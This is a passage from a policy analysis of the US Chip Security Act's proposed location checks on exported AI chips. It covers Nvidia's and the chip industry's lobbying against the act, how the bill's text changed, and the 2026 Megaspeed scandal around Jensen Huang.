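Suppose a Malaysian company wants 10,000 chips in ten monthly shipments of 1,000. Without location checks, a BIS official who approves the order may lose all 10,000 to smugglers before anyone notices. With monthly checks, the official can stop the order after one or two shipments fail the check, so the likely loss is only 1,000 or 2,000 chips. The smaller risk might well persuade the official to approve an order from an unfamiliar buyer that would otherwise be refused.

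In 2024 BIS created a programme that lets approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, in return for inspections and regular reporting. Location checks could make a similar arrangement possible for buyers too small to go through a lengthy approval process.

This argument became much more relevant to Southeast Asia in November 2026, when Commerce extended its licence requirements to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries. Many sellers there hadn't needed a licence before, but now they do, and verification might help them get one. The sales executive who offered to promise the use of Fleet Intelligence in return for approval evidently sees location checks as a way to keep his Malaysian customers.

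Officials may well respond less generously. Cotton's bill asked only for recommendations on looser controls, and Commerce could collect the location data and still refuse the licences. The checks might also uncover more smuggling than expected, which would make officials stricter. Given the shortcomings CSET found, a careful official also wouldn't treat a successful ping as proof that a buyer is honest.

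Remote access, which pings can't detect, is an even bigger obstacle. In the hearing transcript that Hendrix published, Tim Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely. A successful ping would do little to reassure officials who worry mainly about who rents the chips.

### What the sales data would have to show

If Flynn is right, foreign orders for American AI chips should fall after a mandate takes effect, or at least grow more slowly than domestic orders, which the checks wouldn't cover. Huawei should win contracts in places like Malaysia, and some of the buyers should cite tracking as a reason. If supporters are right, BIS should approve more licences for verified buyers, and do so faster, and shipments to their countries should rise as a result.

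Nobody can test either prediction until a mandate takes effect, and Nvidia's published accounts would be a poor test even then. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia attributed $60.1 billion of revenue to customers headquartered in the United States, $27.0 billion to those in Taiwan and $7.9 billion to those in China. The rest of the world, including the Gulf, Malaysia, India and Europe, accounted for $1.3 billion. Buyers in those places purchase far more than that, but largely through American cloud companies and Taiwanese server makers, so if Malaysia stopped buying, the loss might show up under Taiwan.

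Sorting Nvidia's revenue by billing address doesn't show where its products end up. Fortune reported that customers with invoices in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of revenue in the quarter to July 2025, but Nvidia said those products almost always went elsewhere.

Shortages also hide lost customers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, but this growth doesn't show that the pending bill has done no harm, because Nvidia had said in August that it couldn't get enough supplies. If a buyer in Jakarta cancels an order for 1,000 chips and a buyer in Texas takes them the same week, Nvidia's revenue stays the same, though American influence in Indonesia may shrink. The lost sales would reduce revenue only once Nvidia had more chips than its customers wanted.

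Companies and governments hold more useful figures privately. Nvidia and the server makers know which bids they lost and sometimes why. BIS knows how many licences it approves for each country and how long approvals take. Figures on Huawei's exports of AI chips would show whether buyers who left Nvidia switched to Huawei or built less.

IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes Nvidia's new rule requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. Other foreign customers don't have to use it, so the rule could provide an early test of whether tracking drives buyers away. If it does, orders from neoclouds should fall relative to orders from other companies in the same country. Malaysia would be a poor place to test this, because the new licence requirement arrived within two weeks of Nvidia's announcement and could reduce orders by itself. India would be better,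 since the November licence rule doesn't cover it. Even in India, a buyer might accept a condition from Nvidia that it would resent from Congress, so steady sales would be encouraging for supporters of a mandate but wouldn't settle how customers would react to a law.

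## How the lobbying was done and what it changed

The chip industry made these arguments in Washington both publicly and privately. Its associations published letters and statements, and its registered lobbyists filed quarterly reports. Company representatives also talked to the bill's sponsors, and executives talked to the president, but those conversations left little public record.

### Registered lobbyists

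Nvidia expanded its lobbying in Washington before Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In the first quarter of 2024, it paid two outside lobbying firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. A year later it spent close to $1 million in a quarter, while fighting export restrictions that the Biden administration had announced that January.

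SIA's spending has changed much less. It reported $370,000 for the first quarter of 2023 (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2023) and $450,000 for the first quarter of 2026, when the House committee approved the bill (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2026). The 2026 figure was down from a year earlier. The table shows selected quarters.

| Organisation | Quarter | Total lobbying | Report names the Chip Security Act |
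|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | January to March 2025 | Nearly $1 million | Not yet introduced |
| Nvidia | October to December 2025 | $1.46 million | Yes |
| Nvidia | January to March 2026 | $1.29 million | Yes |
| AMD | January to March 2025 | $590,000 | Not yet introduced |
| AMD | July to September 2025 | $1.47 million | Yes |
| AMD | October to December 2025 | $1.67 million | Yes |
| SIA | January to March 2023 | $370,000 | Not yet introduced |
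| Semiconductor Industry Association | July to September 2024 | $400,000 | Not yet introduced |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | January to March 2025 | $500,000 | Not yet introduced |
| SIA | January to March 2026 | $450,000 | Yes |

(For Nvidia's last quarter of 2025, Quiver Quantitative also published a total of $1.44 million, perhaps because the company corrected its report.)

These totals do not show how much was spent on lobbying over location checks. SIA's $450,000 also paid for lobbying on tax credits, visas for skilled workers and rules on industrial chemicals. SIA and Nvidia both use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which leaves out some contacts with officials below the top ranks.

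The reports are more useful for showing who did the lobbying. Nvidia (2026) listed five in-house lobbyists for the first quarter of that year, four of whom had worked in government. Until October 2023, one was legislative director to Michael McCaul, a Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had worked in the White House during Trump's first term, and two had worked for Democrats in Congress. They contacted Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and three White House offices about trade. The report lists the Chip Security Act alongside the AI Overwatch Act and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill about foreign companies that use American chips over the internet.

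Nvidia also hired the lobbying firm Brownstein, which registered ten people to lobby for Nvidia. According to Legis1, they included a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader and, presumably, Ed Royce, another former chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee.

Several other companies and associations lobbied on the bill. SEMI (2026), an association for companies that supply and run chip factories, reported $470,000 in lobbying for the second quarter of 2026. It named the Chip Security Act and listed BIS among the agencies it contacted about trade. One of its trade lobbyists used to work at BIS. Todd's *Lobbying Report* (2025), apparently for the chip-design software company Synopsys, named the bill within ten weeks of its introduction. Thompson's *Lobbying Report* (2025), apparently for Intel, listed it under both manufacturing and trade in October 2025. Filers did not have to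 disclose whether they supported or opposed the bill.

Supporters of tighter controls also spent money on lobbying. Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending first reached $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, and it lobbied on export controls at BIS, among other issues, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

### Tim Teter's role

On 1 December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to persuade lawmakers to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter, a longtime SIA board member, helped direct the association's lobbying.

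The $10.5 million went toward much more than opposing location checks. SIA lobbied on the Chip Security Act, but its report for early 2026 lists the act with seven other chip bills, several of which would restrict sales to China more directly. At the rates in their recent quarterly reports, Nvidia would have needed about two years to spend that much and SIA nearly six, so the figure probably covers several years, several organisations or both.

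A former congressional aide called Nvidia the bill's biggest opponent. That is plausible, given how many lobbyists Nvidia had and how much it stood to lose, but much of the public opposition came from the associations. A company can let an association oppose a bill on its behalf without having to defend the association's claims as its own.

Teter's job also combined keeping Nvidia's chips away from smugglers with overseeing the company's lobbying on a bill to detect smuggling, two responsibilities that can conflict. He oversees Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance operations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). Brian Mast said Huang had identified Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*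 (2026). Teter would have known a great deal about how well existing checks worked, but he also had a reason to present them favourably.

CBS News' sources said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Teter isn't among the five lobbyists listed in Nvidia's report for early 2026. This may not break any rules, because the law generally counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months, and some contacts with officials don't count. As a result, the public reports can leave out a company's most influential advocates.

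Access to Lutnick may matter more if the bill passes, because Huizenga's June 2026 text leaves many decisions to Commerce. A company that lost in Congress could still get much of what it wanted from Commerce.

Nvidia kept expanding its political operation in 2026. In June it hired Bruce Andrews, a former deputy commerce secretary, as chief external affairs officer. He reports to Teter, according to Cherney's *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs*. By late August the company had formed a political action committee (PAC), according to Lee's *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (2026). Companies can't give their own money to congressional candidates, but a PAC like this can pass on donations from employees, up to $5,000 per candidate per election. Both moves came after the House committee's vote on the Chip Security Act.

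### Talks with a sponsor and access to the White House

Bill Foster's account of his technical talks with Nvidia is the best evidence of what the company said about the bill in private. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review judged that the reported admission went further than anything Nvidia had said in public.

If Foster is right, Nvidia was more optimistic about the technology in private than SIA was in public. Both could have been sincere, since SIA speaks for many companies and some may lack Nvidia's engineering expertise. Nobody has reported that Teter wrote or approved SIA's statement. But anyone who heard only from SIA would have come away more pessimistic about the technology than Foster did.

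Huang could take Nvidia's case directly to the president, with mixed results. In April 2025 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. The White House then reportedly paused a plan to restrict H20 exports to China (Fortune, 2025). Within about a week the government restricted the chip anyway, but it relented in July.

On 3 December 2025, Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025). Cotton's bill had been before that committee since May. The story linked the meetings to chip sales to China, so Huang may not have discussed location checks.

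### The bill Nvidia helped to stop

Nvidia's clearest success was against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Supporters wanted it in the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. Nvidia opposed it publicly and privately, and blamed the idea on "doomers", people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. On the day of Huang's meetings, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the act out of the defence bill.

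The White House sided with Nvidia and also lobbied against the measure, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. With that help, Nvidia beat some of its largest customers, the big American cloud companies, which have plenty of money and lobbyists of their own.

That help was harder to get against location checks, because the White House's own AI Action Plan had called for the government to explore them. The GAIN AI Act threatened sales to China, which Trump was willing to allow, whereas the Chip Security Act doesn't forbid any sale. A president who wants to sell more chips abroad might see a location check as a way to make those sales safer.

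### What the industry won in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act moved towards the industry's position on several points, but the order of events doesn't always suggest that public lobbying was the reason.

| What the industry asked for | What the text did | When the text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Not to assume that every data centre has a reliable internet connection | Let Commerce accept inspections or company attestations | July 2025, six days before the associations' letter |
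| No kill switches | Said that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require them | An early form in the same draft, before Reber's post |
| A review before any mandate | Required a study before the first rule | June 2026, 11 months after the letter |
| Lighter reporting duties | Made the duty stricter, then optional | March 2026, then June 2026 |
| No workload verification | Removed it from the list of things to study | June 2026, three months after Flynn criticised it |
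| No mandate except as a last resort | Kept a mandate | Never |

The associations' letter can't have caused changes that the House committee had already drafted. Private conversations might have, since the associations thanked the committee in the letter for consulting industry. The later changes are more consistent with successful lobbying, but they have other plausible explanations. Huizenga may have wanted to win over Commerce, which would have to run the scheme, or senators whose votes he needed for the defence bill. Some critics without a commercial interest also thought the original timetable was too short for untested technology.

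Rehman cited no evidence for the assumption that industry pressure had lengthened the deadlines. Bloomberg Law credited Nvidia with a lobbying win on the GAIN AI Act, but the public record on the Chip Security Act doesn't show who asked for which change. The drafters also made some changes that industry probably didn't want, such as widening Commerce's power to collect information for its register of chips.

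The industry lost badly in committee on the main question, whether to mandate location checks. The Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for the bill, even though Nvidia's lobbyists included a former aide to one of its past chairmen and, apparently, another past chairman. SIA had announced its opposition only three weeks before the vote.

Lobbying may have affected the bill even though the vote was unanimous. Some members who accepted the softer version might have opposed Cotton's, which had a six-month deadline and a path to remote controls. If so, the industry's objections may have made the bill easier to pass. Lobbyists often face this problem, because each concession they win removes a reason for undecided members to vote no.

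The industry also gained time. If Congress had put Cotton's original text in the defence bill of December 2025, Commerce would have had to impose the first requirement by about June 2026. A law passed in December 2026 with a one-year deadline would not require anything until December 2027, which would allow another 18 months of exports without a mandatory check. But most bills take years or never pass, even without determined opponents, so lobbying may not explain the whole delay.

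By early December 2026 the industry was also losing the fight over the defence bill. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act despite ITI's letter and the reported efforts of Nvidia and AMD. The companies might still have won changes to the wording before the negotiators published their final text.

### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia's political position deteriorated in the autumn of 2026 over something that had little to do with lobbying, Jensen Huang's undisclosed past relationship with Alice Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company with tens of thousands of unaccounted-for Nvidia chips. American officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but Beijing denies that she is an agent. Jensen Huang told senators in writing that he never gave her confidential information, did not believe she was a spy and never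 received a government briefing about her.

Huang resigned as chief executive but returned after a brief absence. While he was away, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, as Mollman and Feldman reported from the Senate hearing. The access that had helped Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act was now under investigation. The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

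Teter's interview with House investigators on 2 December added to the company's difficulties. They asked whether Huang had wanted him to talk to the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways from NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). It is remarkable that the company's top lawyer wouldn't rule out this motive, though his answer doesn't show that Huang had it. John Moolenaar accused both men of "alarming cluelessness" about Chinese espionage in *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

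Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, exactly a year after his private meeting with its Republican members. This time Republicans were among his harshest critics. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, to use if he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

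Scott's support for the chip measures became public the same day. The scandal probably helped, because it drew attention to missing chips and made it awkward for any senator to side with Nvidia. But at most it removed an obstacle near the end. It can't explain most of the bill's progress, because the House committee had voted unanimously in March and the push to put the measures in the defence bill was under way by July.

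### What Huang said about new laws

Huang's written testimony contains one sentence about what Nvidia would do if Congress changed the rules: "Whatever the policy outcome," the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". That would include a location-verification law, but it isn't an endorsement of one, since Nvidia would have to obey the law anyway. The testimony doesn't mention location verification as a legal requirement, or any particular bill.

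Huang's tone is still quite different from Reber's 2025 warning about controls built into chips. Huang wrote that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. He announced a new chief compliance officer, a vice president for global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. The chief security officer, the position Reber held when he wrote his warning, will report directly to Huang. These changes to how Nvidia polices itself would be useful with or without a mandate.

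Huang also wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first. That was the stated purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had helped to defeat a year earlier. A general statement of principle is therefore a poor guide to Nvidia's position on legislation, though Huang could consistently support the goal and think the bill a bad way to achieve it. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), senators pressed him mainly on national security, his relationship with Trump and what he knew about diversion.

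His promise to comply leaves Nvidia free to seek changes to the defence bill until Congress votes. If the bill passes, Nvidia could ask Commerce to accept inspections instead of pings, or to let exporters meet the requirement with Fleet Intelligence.
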